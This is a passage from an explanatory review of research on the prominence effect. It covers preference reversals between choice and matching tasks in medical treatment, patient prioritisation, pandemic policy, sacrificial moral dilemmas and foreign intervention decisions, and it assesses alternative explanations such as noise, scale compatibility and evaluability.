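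*Attention and salience in preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel) tested this online with 256 people. While naming a price, one group could see a second bet that closely resembled the alternative from the choice task, and the other group saw black circles instead. Reversals were no less common in the group that could see the second bet. Sixty-four people then did both versions while a camera tracked their eyes, and again seeing the second bet made no difference to the reversal rate.

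Participants did look at the other bet, but only about twice per valuation. Each look lowered the price they put on a long shot by 0.03 or 0.04 units of the experiment's currency, when the average price was about 6.5 units. This is the effect that salience theory predicts, but it was too small to prevent reversals.

These results concern only bets, so salience could still matter when people compare engineers. But seeing options in isolation can't explain the gap between choice and matching, because people see both candidates in both tasks.

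### Can errors account for 68% against 4%?

Symmetrical errors can't produce the traffic-accident result, but *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* proves that skewed errors averaging zero could produce almost any pair of shares, including this one. Suppose everyone's true figure for the missing cost is $50 million. In choice, 68% of people overestimate it by $10 million and the rest underestimate it by $21.25 million. The errors average zero, but 68% choose the safer programme. In matching, 4% overestimate it by $10 million and the rest underestimate it by about $0.4 million.

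This account keeps preferences stable only by assuming that most people act as if the safer programme were worth $60 million when they choose and just under $50 million when they match. If errors regularly favour lives in choice but not in matching, that pattern is the prominence effect, and the sceptic still has to explain it.

The sceptic could instead argue that people choose correctly but their matching answers drift towards a default, which could create a gap of any size. For example, someone who values a life at $1 million should write $82 million for the missing cost. If their answer drifts halfway towards the other programme's $12 million, they write $47 million, which wrongly favours the cheaper programme.

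But the same pull should help the safer programme when the blank is a number of deaths. Someone who values a life at $0.4 million prefers the cheaper programme and should write about 462 deaths for the safer one. A pull halfway to the other programme's 570 would make the answer 516. That is more than the real figure of 500, so the answer would favour the safer programme. We would then expect many answers to favour it, but only 4% did across all the blanks.

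The default would have to favour the cheaper programme whichever figure is missing, as an equal cost per life does. But a person who aims for an equal cost per life is following a method rather than making a random mistake. The sceptical account is then hard to distinguish from strategy compatibility, which already says that people reason with quantities when they match. A pull towards the middle of a price list can't explain the gap either, because people who match fill in a blank and see no list.

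Slovic's older design, in which students chose between options that contained their own matching answers, is also hard to explain by random error. If a student's figure is as likely to be too high as too low, and the later choice has a separate symmetrical error, the option with the filled-in figure should win half the time. Students who write unusually high figures may choose that option more often, but those who write unusually low ones should balance them. Yet 78% of first choices went to the option that was better on the primary attribute, although tie-breaking could still account for that result.

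Noise and a real change of weight could also work together. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals in bets to the combination of random choice and the way people have to respond. For road safety, researchers could estimate the contribution of each by offering the safer programme at many costs and finding the cost at which people choose it half the time. If errors and preferences are symmetrical and only the size of the errors differs between tasks, that cost should equal the median matching answer. The 1988 results suggest that this cost would be above $55 million and the median matching answer below $55 million, but they don't show how far apart the two are.

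## What happens when lives are at stake?

In the traffic-accident problem, lives counted for more when people chose a programme than when they filled in a missing figure. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in decisions about medical treatments, groups of patients and a pandemic, and Slovic has used it to explain why governments so often fail to stop mass killings abroad. Lives tend to count for more in choices that set them against money, but not in all of these cases. When two projects help different kinds of patients, people often choose the one that saves fewer lives, and Slovic argues that foreign lives count for less when they compete with national security.

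### Paying for a safer treatment

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson and colleagues asked 1,217 Swedish adults to imagine that they worked in health care and had to compare two treatments for the same illness. In one scenario, about 1,000 adults had a cancer that would kill them within a year if untreated. One treatment cost 1,000,000 kronor per patient, and 1% of patients died during it. Nobody died from the other treatment, and participants filled in its missing cost to make the two equally attractive.

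A second scenario involved about 300 people who were bedridden and in severe pain from a slipped disc. The riskier treatment left 2% of patients paralysed from the waist down, and the safer one paralysed nobody.

Each answer implies a value for safety. Someone who fills in 1,200,000 kronor for the cancer treatment would pay 200,000 kronor more per patient to remove a 1% risk of death. For all 1,000 patients, the safer treatment would cost an extra 200 million kronor and prevent ten deaths, so this person values each death avoided at 20 million kronor.

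After some unrelated questions, the participants saw both scenarios again with their own figures filled in, and chose a treatment. The researchers repeated the experiment with members of an international society for priority setting in health care. Most of these experts had worked on priority setting as researchers, policy makers or clinicians.

| Group | Scenario | People with usable answers | Chose the safer treatment |
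|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | Cancer | 660 of 1,217 | 90% |
| Swedish public | Slipped disc | 844 of 1,217 | 94% |
| Experts | Cancer | 107 of 126 | 81% |
| Experts | Slipped disc | 113 of 126 | 86% |

The percentages exclude anyone who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than that of the riskier one, a rule the researchers set in advance. This removed 46% of the public in the cancer scenario and 31% in the other. The rule is reasonable because a person who writes 1,000,000 kronor later sees two treatments at the same price and can choose the safer one without giving anything up.

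The excluded people's views are less clear. The researchers believe that most were protesting against putting a price on health, in which case they would probably have chosen the safer treatment at any price. Others may have misunderstood the task. If we count all the excluded people as showing no effect, the share of the whole public sample that chose the safer treatment at a matched price falls to 49% for cancer and 65% for the slipped disc.

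The exclusions also complicate the comparison between the public and the experts. The experts chose the safer treatment significantly less often, but they also gave far fewer unusable answers. Of all the experts who finished the survey, 69% and 77% chose the safer treatment, which are higher shares than the public's. So the experiment doesn't show that expertise weakens the prominence effect. It does suggest that expertise doesn't remove the effect, since the experts who had worked on priority setting chose the safer treatment in 82% and 87% of cases.

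Persson and colleagues acknowledge that their results may show how common the effect is but not how large. Someone who wrote 1,200,000 kronor and then chose the safer treatment has shown only that they value avoiding a death at 20 million kronor or more. They might have switched at 1,210,000 kronor, in which case safety was little more than a tiebreaker. Or they might have kept choosing the safer treatment at 2,000,000 kronor, which would imply a value of at least 100 million kronor. The researchers suggest asking how much the cost would have to rise before people switched, and predict that it would have to rise substantially.

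The matching answers might also have been too low. People always had to fill in the cost of the safer treatment, so scale compatibility would lead them to give cost extra weight in matching. They might also have started from the 1,000,000 kronor figure they were shown and adjusted too little. In either case, choosing the safer treatment would have reflected their real preference. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because Slovic's early experiments had ruled out biased matching as the cause. But Slovic varied which figure was missing, so his results are weaker evidence about an experiment in which the cost was always missing.

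Another limit is that the safer treatment removed the risk completely in both scenarios. The researchers think the effect might be weaker if people compared risks of 1% and 2%.

They conclude that people who set health-care priorities are likely to neglect opportunity costs, the benefits that the same money could have bought elsewhere. In the example above, the extra 200 million kronor would pay for the riskier treatment for another 200 patients, about 198 of whom would survive it. The scenario didn't mention this alternative, and participants might have weighed the cost differently if it had described the patients who would go without treatment.

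### Choosing whom to save

In most of the dilemmas that Erlandsson and colleagues studied, the two projects cost the same and differed in whom they would help. In the gender dilemma described earlier, some participants filled in how many men would equal 100 women, and others did the reverse. About half of the participants in the Swedish study filled in a survival rate instead of a number of patients.

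The Swedish participants, mostly students, did the matching on paper, and 150 of them made the choices by email at least a month later. In the second study, 435 Americans did both tasks in one online session. The great majority had valued women and men equally, so they later chose between projects that would save the same number of people, and choosing the women did not mean saving fewer patients.

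The preference for female patients was stronger among female participants. Of the people who had valued both equally, 97% of the Swedish women and 67% of the Swedish men chose the female patients, as did 91% of the American women and 74% of the American men.

Other features led more people to value one group above the other. If someone thinks that treating 100 existing patients is as good as treating 150 future ones, they later choose between those two options, and choosing the existing patients means treating 50 fewer. The table separates people who chose between equal numbers from those for whom choosing the group with the feature meant treating fewer patients. Each cell gives the Swedish figure first, then the American.

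| Feature of the project | Valued both groups equally in matching | Chose the feature when the projects were otherwise equal | Chose the feature when it meant saving fewer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | 88%, 95% | 84%, 82% | 70%, 60% |
| Children rather than adults | 31%, 57% | 82%, 88% | 73%, 83% |
| People from one's own country | 76%, 81% | 94%, 90% | 76%, 73% |
| People who don't smoke and drink | 30%, 46% | 89%, 83% | 69%, 73% |
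| Existing rather than future patients | 19%, 15% | 100%, 98% | 74%, 82% |
| No risk of a deadly side effect | 17%, 26% | 93%, 97% | 59%, 59% |

For gender, the last column covers only 25 people because so few had valued women more highly. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether people would sacrifice men to save fewer women. Erlandsson's later experiments suggest that most would not, since a majority chose the project for men when it could treat two more patients.

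The evidence that people are willing to save fewer lives is much stronger for children and existing patients. A person who says that 100 existing patients are worth 150 future ones has already accepted that saving fewer patients can be better, so choosing to save fewer is not inconsistent by itself. The inconsistency is that people who had called two projects equally attractive then mostly chose the one for children or existing patients. As in the treatment experiment, a small preference for existing patients could produce that pattern. The researchers counted choices but did not measure how many more patients people would have given up.

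They also suggest that the matching answers may have stayed too close to 100, the figure printed for the other project. Suppose a participant values 100 existing patients as much as 300 future ones, but answers 150. When the choice comes, they strongly prefer the existing patients and choose them, even though they weigh the attributes the same way as before. This explanation works less well for gender, where 100 was probably the answer most people meant to give.

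Some participants seem to have misunderstood the matching task. Of the 92 people whose answers implied that an adult's life was worth more than a child's, 91 later chose the project for children. The researchers suspected that some people who thought an adult was worth 75% as much as a child had written that 75 adults were equivalent to 100 children, which implies that an adult is worth more. The last column of the table excludes those answers and still shows a majority for every feature, so such mistakes can't explain it.

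Two other dilemmas gave mixed results. One compared patients who would certainly die without treatment with patients who had a 30% chance of surviving without it. When participants had to choose, 79% of the Swedes favoured the patients facing certain death, but only 46% of the Americans did. In the other dilemma, which only the Swedes saw, participants imagined that they had partly caused one group's disease. Most chose to help that group when either choice would save the same number of people, but only 39% did so when it meant saving fewer.

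As a check, the American study also asked people to choose between two identical projects, and they split almost evenly, 47% to 53%. Forcing people to choose therefore doesn't create a large majority by itself, so it is harder to dismiss the 82% preference for the women as a result of how the researchers presented the options.

### A prominence effect without a majority

For *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*, Maaravi and Heller recruited 420 people in Britain on 22 April 2020, early in the country's first lockdown. The two programmes had the same figures as in the traffic-accident problem, but the costs were in pounds and the deaths were from the virus in one small town. Participants outside the control group imagined making policy for either the treasury or the health ministry.

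Half of the participants chose a programme. The rest did not see the cost of the programme that saved more lives. They first said whether a cost of £55 million would make the programmes equally attractive, then typed their own figure. The last column is their average answer minus £12 million, divided by the 70 extra lives.

| Role | Chose the costlier programme | Found £55 million too high | Average price in matching | Value per extra life |
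|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 31% | 95% | £15.9 million | £55,000 |
| Health ministry | 41% | 97% | £16.4 million | £63,000 |
| No role | 47% | 98% | £16.2 million | £60,000 |

Most people in every group chose the cheaper programme, but the prominence effect still holds, because far fewer people favoured the costlier programme in matching than in choice. The difference between the tasks is at least 45 percentage points for the control group, 38 for the health role and 26 for the treasury role.

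The costlier programme is better only for people who value each extra life at more than about £610,000, roughly ten times the value implied by the average matching answer. If choosing increased the weight on lives by a factor of about 5.3, as in the traffic-accident problem, a British participant whose matching answer implied £60,000 per life would value a life at about £320,000 when choosing. That is still below £610,000, so they would take the cheaper programme despite the much greater weight on lives.

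The roles influenced choice more than matching. People in the treasury role chose the costlier programme 16 percentage points less often than the control group, a barely statistically significant difference. The health role did not significantly change choices. In matching, average prices differed by only about £0.5 million across all three roles.

Maaravi and Heller suggest that the lockdown had made people more aware of economic costs, which could explain why fewer of them chose the costlier programme than in 1988. This is plausible, but they didn't run the same experiment before or after the lockdown. Their participants also came from a different country and era than those in the 1988 study, and read about a virus instead of traffic accidents.

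The matching answers are harder to accept at face value. An average of about £16 million means that participants would pay only £4 million more to save 70 additional lives. At that price, the larger programme would cost about £160,000 per life saved, compared with £400,000 for the cheaper one. A few participants may value lives that little, but it seems more likely that many stayed too close to the £12 million they had just read. Random error could also produce gaps of this size, so the experiment is better evidence that the two tasks give different answers than that people give lives more weight when choosing.

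The researchers mention two further weaknesses. Sums in the tens of millions may have meant little to participants, and none of the roles required policymaking experience. The experts in the Swedish treatment study had such experience, though they compared medical treatments and knew the cost per patient.

### Revising a list of treatments

Governments and insurers often have to rank hundreds of treatments. A commission in the US state of Oregon tried ranking them by *cost-effectiveness*, the benefit of a treatment relative to its cost. Its list of 709 pairs of conditions and treatments placed surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy at about the same level as some dental caps. The commission found such results unacceptable and stopped using cost-effectiveness as the only basis for its priorities.

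Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, proposed that the prominence effect may help explain why people want to revise such lists. Someone who judges treatments one at a time may consider both benefit and cost, but may pay more attention to benefit when looking over the finished list. Suppose one treatment costs $100 per patient and provides 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, while another costs $10,000 per patient and provides one, equivalent to a year in full health. A million dollars buys 100 quality-adjusted life years with either treatment, but the expensive one does far more for each patient, so people may want to move it up the list.

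In the first experiment, 70 people rated the value of 16 treatments on a scale from 0 to 100. For some ratings, they knew the costs and took them into account. The researchers used a set of those ratings to rank the treatments. The participants then saw the ranked list, with costs, and said which treatments they would move up or down.

Among the 47 people who made any changes, the average correlation between a treatment's cost and a move up the list was 0.11, which was small but statistically significant. People thus tended to move costly treatments above the places their own ratings had given them. They also wanted to raise treatments they had rated as more beneficial when ignoring cost. Both results fit the prominence effect, since the ratings that produced the list had already taken cost into account.

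In another experiment, the participants judged only benefit, and the researchers divided those judgments by cost to make the list. The correlation rose to about 0.4. It hardly changed when the researchers asked people how many lives saved would be as good as giving a treatment to 100 patients, or when each entry on the list began with the number of patients a million dollars would treat. The participants apparently hadn't just overlooked how many people the cheaper treatments could help.

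The higher correlation may not mean a stronger prominence effect. Dividing by cost assumes that a treatment must do ten times as much good to justify ten times the price, an assumption the participants had never agreed to. When they took cost into account themselves in the first experiment, a tenfold increase in cost lowered their ratings by only about 2.5 points. Dividing by cost can also produce rankings that almost anyone would change. In this example, the costs come from the experiments and the benefit ratings are invented.

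| Treatment | Benefit rating | Cost | Benefit per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing warts from the hands | 5 | $300 | 16.7 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 80 | $5,000 | 16.0 |

Wart removal ranks first by benefit per $1,000. A person who moves insulin above it might be ignoring cost, but they might also have realised that they rated wart removal too highly. If they lowered that rating from 5 to 1, the benefit of wart removal per $1,000 would fall to 3.3, well below that of insulin.

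Baron and Ubel found some support for this second explanation. In an experiment with 66 people, some of the rating questions first asked whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. People gave lower ratings after that question, and they wanted to move treatments toward those more careful ratings. Baron and Ubel think that people overrate small benefits on a numerical scale, and that this adds to the effect of paying more attention to benefit when they review the list.

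The experiments also differ from the usual comparison between choice and matching, because participants rated treatments and then revised a list. In other experiments, ratings often resemble choices. Baron and Ubel treat revising the list as something like a choice, which is reasonable but untested here. They also allow that some people may follow a *rule of rescue*, giving priority to those in immediate danger even when another treatment would do more good for the money. If someone followed that rule consistently, the prominence effect wouldn't be needed to explain why they moved heart-attack treatment up the list.

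The researchers advise anyone who dislikes such a list to redo the underlying judgments more carefully instead of moving treatments around by intuition. But their participants were internet volunteers judging imaginary policies. These experiments can't show whether the prominence effect contributed to the failure of Oregon's list.

### National security and lives abroad

In *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words*, Slovic (2015) extended his early conjecture about defence and trade alliances to mass killings in other countries. He proposed that national security is the primary attribute when a government considers whether to intervene, and that it outweighs the lives of foreign civilians even when leaders sincerely say they want to save them.

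Delaney and Slovic (2019), in *Countering the Prominence Effect*, explain how national security might come to outweigh saving foreign lives in leaders' decisions. Leaders value the lives of both foreign civilians and their own soldiers, but they may have no idea how many soldiers to risk to prevent a given number of killings. They also have to justify their decision to the public, the legislature and other nations, and national security is usually easier to defend than the rescue of unnamed people abroad. Security then draws their attention away from the humanitarian aim, probably without their noticing.

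Delaney and Slovic present this as a hypothesis and support it partly with other researchers' psychological studies. In one study, people sought safety first and only then tried to maintain a positive moral image. Other work found that people with secure relationships respond more easily to the suffering of others. Both results suggest that feeling unsafe can make people less concerned about strangers. But neither compares choice with matching, so safety might have had the same priority in both tasks. The experiments on treatments and patients don't test the hypothesis either, because none of them set foreign lives against national security.

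The rest of the case comes from history. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human Rights*, contrasts President Obama's statement that preventing genocide was a core moral responsibility with the weak international response to the killings in Darfur and Syria. He considers two other explanations: *psychic numbing*, in which people feel less as the number of victims grows, and *pseudoinefficacy*, in which thinking about people they can't help makes them feel that helping anyone is pointless. He argues that something more must be involved, because well-informed senior officials who were not numbed still decided against intervening.

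A speech about moral responsibility shows that a president values foreign lives, but unlike a matching answer, it doesn't specify how many of those lives would justify a given risk to the country. Without that number, we can't say that the decision gave security more weight than the president's own trade-off did.

Slovic's examples also include presidents' statements that put security first. Obama called the safety of Americans his most important obligation as president, and in 2013 he said that American security had to be his "bottom line" on Syria, where about 80,000 people had died. President Bush had described preventing another attack as the most important part of his job. These statements are good evidence that both presidents considered security the more important attribute. But they also make the decisions look less inconsistent, because a president who says security comes first and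 then chooses it is following his stated priority.

Leaders may have had other reasons for not acting. In one of Slovic's own examples, a recorded conversation, Secretary of State John Kerry said that Congress would never agree to use force in Syria. An official might also doubt that an intervention would save many lives, or fear that it would start a larger war. In each case, the official could decline to intervene without giving security more weight than usual.

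Delaney and Slovic acknowledge that such decisions are more complicated than comparing two attributes, and that the attributes can overlap. Keeping a state from collapsing, for example, may both save civilians and prevent terrorist groups from spreading. Delaney and Slovic also discuss a related argument by the security analyst Michael Mazarr that officials sometimes act on an *imperative*, a strategic, political or personal demand that feels too urgent for them to compare consequences. Acting on an imperative could produce the same inaction as the prominence effect, but it could also lead a government to rush into an intervention for humanitarian reasons.

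Other accounts differ in how firmly they state the idea. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020) quotes Slovic as saying that humanitarian values "seem to collapse" in competition with national and economic security. *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide* presents the prominence effect as one reason governments may fail to save lives. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Prominence Effect* infers that the effect plays a role from the United States' failures to stop genocides. That inference starts from cases where the government did not act. A fair test would also include interventions that went ahead, and cases where security and humanitarian aims favoured the same decision.

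An experiment could test the psychological part of the hypothesis more directly. One group of former officials could say how many civilians an intervention would have to save to justify 50 expected deaths among their own soldiers. Another group could be told how many civilians the intervention would save and decide whether to go ahead. If the typical answer in the first group was 5,000, but most of the second group refused to intervene to save 20,000, security would have counted for more in the second group's choices than in the first group's answers. Secrecy makes real deliberations hard to study, as Delaney and Slovic point out, but it wouldn't prevent an experiment with invented cases.

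## Which attribute becomes the prominent one?

Slovic's account of genocide depends on national security being the primary attribute, and the presidents' statements support that claim independently of their decisions. Without such statements, it would be circular to say that governments chose security because it was primary, since their choice would be the only evidence that it was.

A test of the prominence effect is circular if the researcher uses its results to decide which attribute is prominent. If two attributes have different relative weights in choice and in matching, one of them must weigh more in choice than in matching. A researcher who labels that attribute prominent will always find a prominence effect, whatever the attributes are. The hypothesis can fail only if the researcher identifies the prominent attribute on other grounds.

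### Identifying it without looking at the choices

Most researchers equate prominence with importance. Evangelidis defines it as relative attribute importance, but Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) define the prominent attribute as the "most important or salient" one. The most salient attribute may not be the most important. For example, a painful symptom may attract more attention than a small difference in survival, even from someone who thinks survival matters more.

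| Way to identify the primary attribute | Where researchers used it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people which attribute matters more | Slovic's ten matched pairs | People gave their ratings after their first choices |
| Tell people which attribute matters more | The engineer problem | The instruction also gives people a defence for their choice |
| Measure which attribute weighs more in matching | Medical treatments in Selart and colleagues | The weights depend on which figure is missing |
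| Assume it | Traffic accidents, pollution, the Swedish treatments | The assumption may be wrong |
| Find which attribute is easier to judge in a single option | Pretests by Lemli and Landy | An attribute can be easy to judge but unimportant |
| Ask which option is easier to justify | Simonson's work on the attraction effect | He didn't compare choice with matching |

Some psychologists would also look at *affect*, the strength of feeling an attribute arouses. Researchers could measure it by asking a separate group how strongly they feel about each attribute, but none of the experiments in the table included this measure.

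Assuming which attribute is prominent is risky, as Montgomery and colleagues found when very few students preferred larger portions to tastier food. If they had looked only at the choices, they could have relabelled taste as the primary attribute and counted the problem as a success.

### Survival against symptoms

Lemli and Landy studied two attributes whose order of importance is debatable. Participants compared programmes for treating an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients but left them with a symptom during treatment, such as eczema, migraine or depression. The other removed the symptom but saved fewer. Some participants said which programme was more ethical to fund, some rated both, and others filled in a missing survival rate to make the two equally ethical.

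The table gives the average share of preferences that favoured the programme with the higher survival rate.

| Participants | Choice | Rating | Choice and rating combined | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 American adults, each doing one task | 57% | 62% | 60% | 85% |
| 138 students, each doing matching and one other task | 46% | 42% | 44% | 59% |

Survival counted for less in choice than in matching, and among the adults this was true for all nine pairs. If survival is the primary attribute, the result is the opposite of a prominence effect. Lemli and Landy doubt that the primary attribute is so clear. They note that one could make a case for survival, but also for symptom relief, because painful symptoms arouse strong feelings and mean something without any comparison. They reported no separate measure of importance to settle the question.

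A survey might not settle it either, since people can rank attributes in general but choose between specific amounts of them. Almost everyone would say that survival matters more than eczema. But the survival rates differed by at most 12 percentage points, and someone could also think, without contradiction, that avoiding eczema is worth giving up a few of those points.

The adult experiment excluded 102 of the 251 people who completed it because they failed a comprehension check. In the check, one programme saved 78% of patients and removed the symptom, while the other saved 40% and left it. Anyone who judged the second programme more ethical had apparently misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. The researchers suggest that some people answered carelessly because the instructions described the check as a warm-up. The student experiment is reassuring because it kept 138 of the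 144 people who finished both sessions and found a difference in the same direction.

Each student did both tasks, at least 13 days apart, so the researchers could also count individual reversals. On average across the nine pairs, 29% of students favoured survival in matching but symptom relief in the other task, while 17% did the opposite. Random error of the same size in both tasks would have produced equal numbers of the two kinds of reversal. Students who did better on a test of analytic thinking reversed less often, though the correlation was only −0.25.

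The result is harder to interpret because survival was always a percentage and the symptom was always a verbal description. Survival may have gained weight in matching because it was numerical. Lemli and Landy don't consider this a serious problem, since a survival rate is by nature a number. That supports the realism of their scenarios, but we still can't tell whether importance or numerical form caused the difference.

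Because symptoms had no number, participants always filled in a survival rate. Scale compatibility would give survival extra weight in that task, and so would insufficient adjustment. Suppose programme A saves 88% of patients but leaves them with migraines, while programme B saves 82% and prevents the migraines. A participant who thinks preventing the migraines is worth ten points of survival prefers B. But if they start from the survival rate they can see and adjust it only half as far as they should, their answer favours A whichever rate is missing.

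| Missing figure | Real value | Answer that fits the participant's view | Answer after adjusting halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's survival rate | 88% | 92% | 87% |
| B's survival rate | 82% | 78% | 83% |

The beach clean-up problem is similar, because only its costs were numbers. If people adjusted too little when matching, their answers would always favour the cheaper programme, which would look like a prominence effect for pollution. The engineer problem is better evidence that importance matters, because both of its attributes are scores and participants can be asked to fill in either one.

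The difference between numbers and words may also explain why these results conflict with those of Selart and colleagues, who described both effectiveness and pain relief with numbers. Lemli and Landy suggest describing suffering with a pain score, such as 5 out of 10 for one programme and 1 out of 10 for the other. If survival then gained weight in choice, the numerical form of survival would probably explain their original result.

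### Killing one person to save many

Similar results come from *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone kills one person to save others. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 719 participants, and *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for several experiments in the project. In one version of each dilemma, someone killed a person directly and violently to save 100 others, while in the other, someone killed a person through an intervening mechanism to save five.

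The figures below are average shares of dilemmas in which people judged, or implied in matching, that the direct killing was more morally right.

| Participants | Other task | Result in other task | Result in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 people, each doing one task | Choice | 60% | 92% |
| 93 people, each doing one task | Rating | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, each doing both tasks | Choice or rating | 53% | 86% |

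The act that saved more people did better in matching than in direct choice. Anyone who expected the number of lives to be the primary attribute would again have predicted the opposite. Judging by affect would probably have led them to the right attribute, the violence.

But here too the missing figure was always a number of lives. To favour the indirect killing, a person's answer had to imply that a direct killing must save more than 100 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. A participant who started from five and went up to 40 would have demanded eight times as many lives and still favoured the direct killing. Many people may not have been willing to write a figure large enough to match the reluctance to kill directly that they showed when they chose.

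Another of these experiments involved no second act. Some participants judged whether it would be right to kill one person directly to save 50, and on average they agreed in 4.0 of six dilemmas. Others stated the smallest number of lives saved that would make the killing right, and their answers implied approval at 50 lives in 5.6 of the six. With no second act, they couldn't have started from the number of lives it would save, but they could still have started from the one person killed. Scale compatibility could also have given the number of lives extra weight.

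In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) found reversals when 115 people compared how strongly they believed that each act was forbidden, permissible or required. Matching again produced more judgments based on the number of lives. So the pattern doesn't depend on asking which act is more right, but the experiment used the same contrast between a number and a description of violence.

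### Side by side or one at a time

People may also neglect an important attribute because they can't tell what its value means. Hsee (1996) used this idea in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* to explain preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation. An attribute that is hard to judge alone should gain weight in joint evaluation, where people can compare the two options.

Lemli and Landy describe a study of people judging health-care providers. Travel distance predicted their judgments better when they saw one provider at a time, while a procedure's success rate counted for more when they compared providers. Few people know whether a 28% success rate is good without another rate to compare it with, though most know whether a two-hour journey is long.

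The sacrificial dilemmas gave similar results. Landy and colleagues ran an experiment with 305 people. Those who saw only the direct killings, each saving 100 people, gave them an average moral rating of 0.13, while those who saw only the indirect killings, each saving five, rated them 1.32. People who saw both gave the direct killings 0.59 and the indirect ones 0.50. Because these last two ratings were nearly equal, the experiment is better evidence that the number of lives saved counted for more when people saw both than that people came to prefer the direct killings.

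Lemli and Landy had 126 people rate the cancer programmes. Those who saw both programmes in a pair gave an average of about 6.6 to the one with higher survival and 5.5 to the one without the symptom. Those who saw one programme per page rated the two about equally. The researchers excluded another 123 people who failed the comprehension check, but including them didn't change the pattern. They also chose the symptoms and survival rates partly because these had produced such a contrast in pretests, so the experiment shows that the contrast can occur but probably overstates how often it would with symptoms and survival rates picked at random.

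In their first experiment, people who rated programmes also saw both at once. If we combine the experiments, survival weighed least when people saw one programme at a time, more when they chose or rated with both in view, and most when they did a matching task. So whether survival appears to gain or lose weight in choice depends on which task we compare choice with.

People see both options in choice and in matching, so evaluability matters only when either task is compared with separate evaluation. It may help explain why Montgomery's students barely favoured the primary attribute when they judged options on separate pages. An engineer's technical knowledge score of 86 is hard to judge without another candidate's score. Technical knowledge might therefore get more weight in a choice because the scores can be compared, whether or not it is the more important attribute.

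The two explanations can lead to opposite predictions when the more important attribute is the easier one to judge alone. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, distinguish *comparable* attributes, such as price, from *enriched* ones, such as brand name. Shoppers can easily subtract one price from another, while brand names are harder to compare but often more informative about a single product. In their studies, price tended to weigh more when people compared products directly, and brand when people rated products individually.

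Suppose a shopper thinks brand matters more than price. The prominence hypothesis predicts that brand will weigh more in choice than in matching. If separate ratings behave like matching, because people give a number in both, brand should also weigh more in choice than in those ratings. Nowlis and Simonson's account predicts that it will weigh less. Their results are therefore a problem for any theory that predicts the more important attribute will weigh more in choice than in every other task.

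These results don't contradict the original comparison between choice and matching. Brand could weigh least in matching, more in choice and most in separate ratings, as symptom relief did in Lemli and Landy's experiments. This order is harder to reconcile with Fischer and Hawkins's finding that the more important attribute weighed less in ratings than in choice. The form of the attribute might explain the difference, because a quality score is easier to compare than a brand name. An experiment could test this by presenting the same quality information as a brand in one condition and as a score in another.

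### Exactly zero

An attribute can also get extra weight when it takes a particular value, such as zero deaths. Zhang and Slovic (2017), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, found that people strongly preferred options that might result in no deaths, even when the expected number of deaths was relatively high. For example, suppose 300 people are in danger, and these are the two plans.

| Plan | Described as deaths | Described as lives saved | Average deaths |
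|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100 die | 200 live | 100 |
| Uncertain | Even chance that 0 or 260 die | Even chance that 300 or 40 live | 130 |

The uncertain plan leads to 30 more deaths on average, but it might prevent every death. Zhang and Slovic found that a possible zero was attractive when they described outcomes as losses, as in the column of deaths, but not when they described the same kind of outcome as gains.

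The prominence effect is one proposed explanation, because an option that might lead to no deaths is easy to defend. But it doesn't easily explain why the wording makes a difference. "Everyone might live" seems about as easy to defend as "nobody might die", so a need for a defence should make both attractive. People also tend to take more risks when they think in terms of losses, which could add to the preference for an uncertain plan. A strong preference in choice is a prominence effect only if the attribute weighs less in matching than in choice.

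The appeal of reducing a risk to zero may still have influenced some experiments on prominence. In the Swedish study, for instance, it could have added to the large majorities for the safer treatment, since that treatment removed the risk completely.

### A model of changing weights

Most accounts of prominence take the primary attribute as given. Arad and Maltz (2021), in *Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making*, instead propose a model that predicts which attribute, or *dimension*, will gain weight when the options change. In their model, a desirable dimension is *turned on* in an option if its value is above zero, and an undesirable dimension is turned on if its value is exactly zero. The weight of a dimension depends on how often it is turned on across all the options:

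*weight of a dimension* = *g*(*options in which it is turned on* / *total for all dimensions*)

The function *g* is increasing, so a dimension that is turned on more often has more weight. To test the model, Arad and Maltz asked 201 Israeli adults where an employer should put a bonus. They could choose a checking account, a savings plan with 4% interest, or a stock that might gain 14% or lose 5%. The checking account paid no interest for about half of the participants and 2% for the rest.

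If we simplify by assuming that only the checking account offers liquidity and only the stock offers high returns, the model works as follows.

| Dimension | Turned on when checking pays 0% | Share of total | Turned on when checking pays 2% | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gains | Savings plan | 1/3 | Savings plan, checking account | 1/2 |
| Liquidity | Checking account | 1/3 | Checking account | 1/4 |
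| High returns | Stock | 1/3 | Stock | 1/4 |

Paying interest on the checking account draws attention to safe gains, where the savings plan is better. Under the model, adding interest can therefore make fewer people choose the checking account. Its share fell from 23% to 11%, while the savings plan's rose from 50% to 64%. Interest of just 0.1% had a similar effect in another experiment with 207 people. When Arad and Maltz removed the savings plan from the options, the interest made almost no difference, so people didn't seem to think that interest made the account worse in itself.

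The researchers also asked other people to list the most prominent characteristics of each investment without choosing one. Their answers showed a similar shift towards safe gains when the checking account paid interest. Most studies of the prominence effect lack an independent measure like this, which identifies what people notice before they have a choice to explain.

Zero has the opposite effect when an attribute is undesirable, making that attribute count for more. In one experiment, 393 people ranked three ways of splitting money between themselves and someone else. When one split was exactly equal, and so had zero inequality, people were more inclined to rank the other two by how unequal they were.

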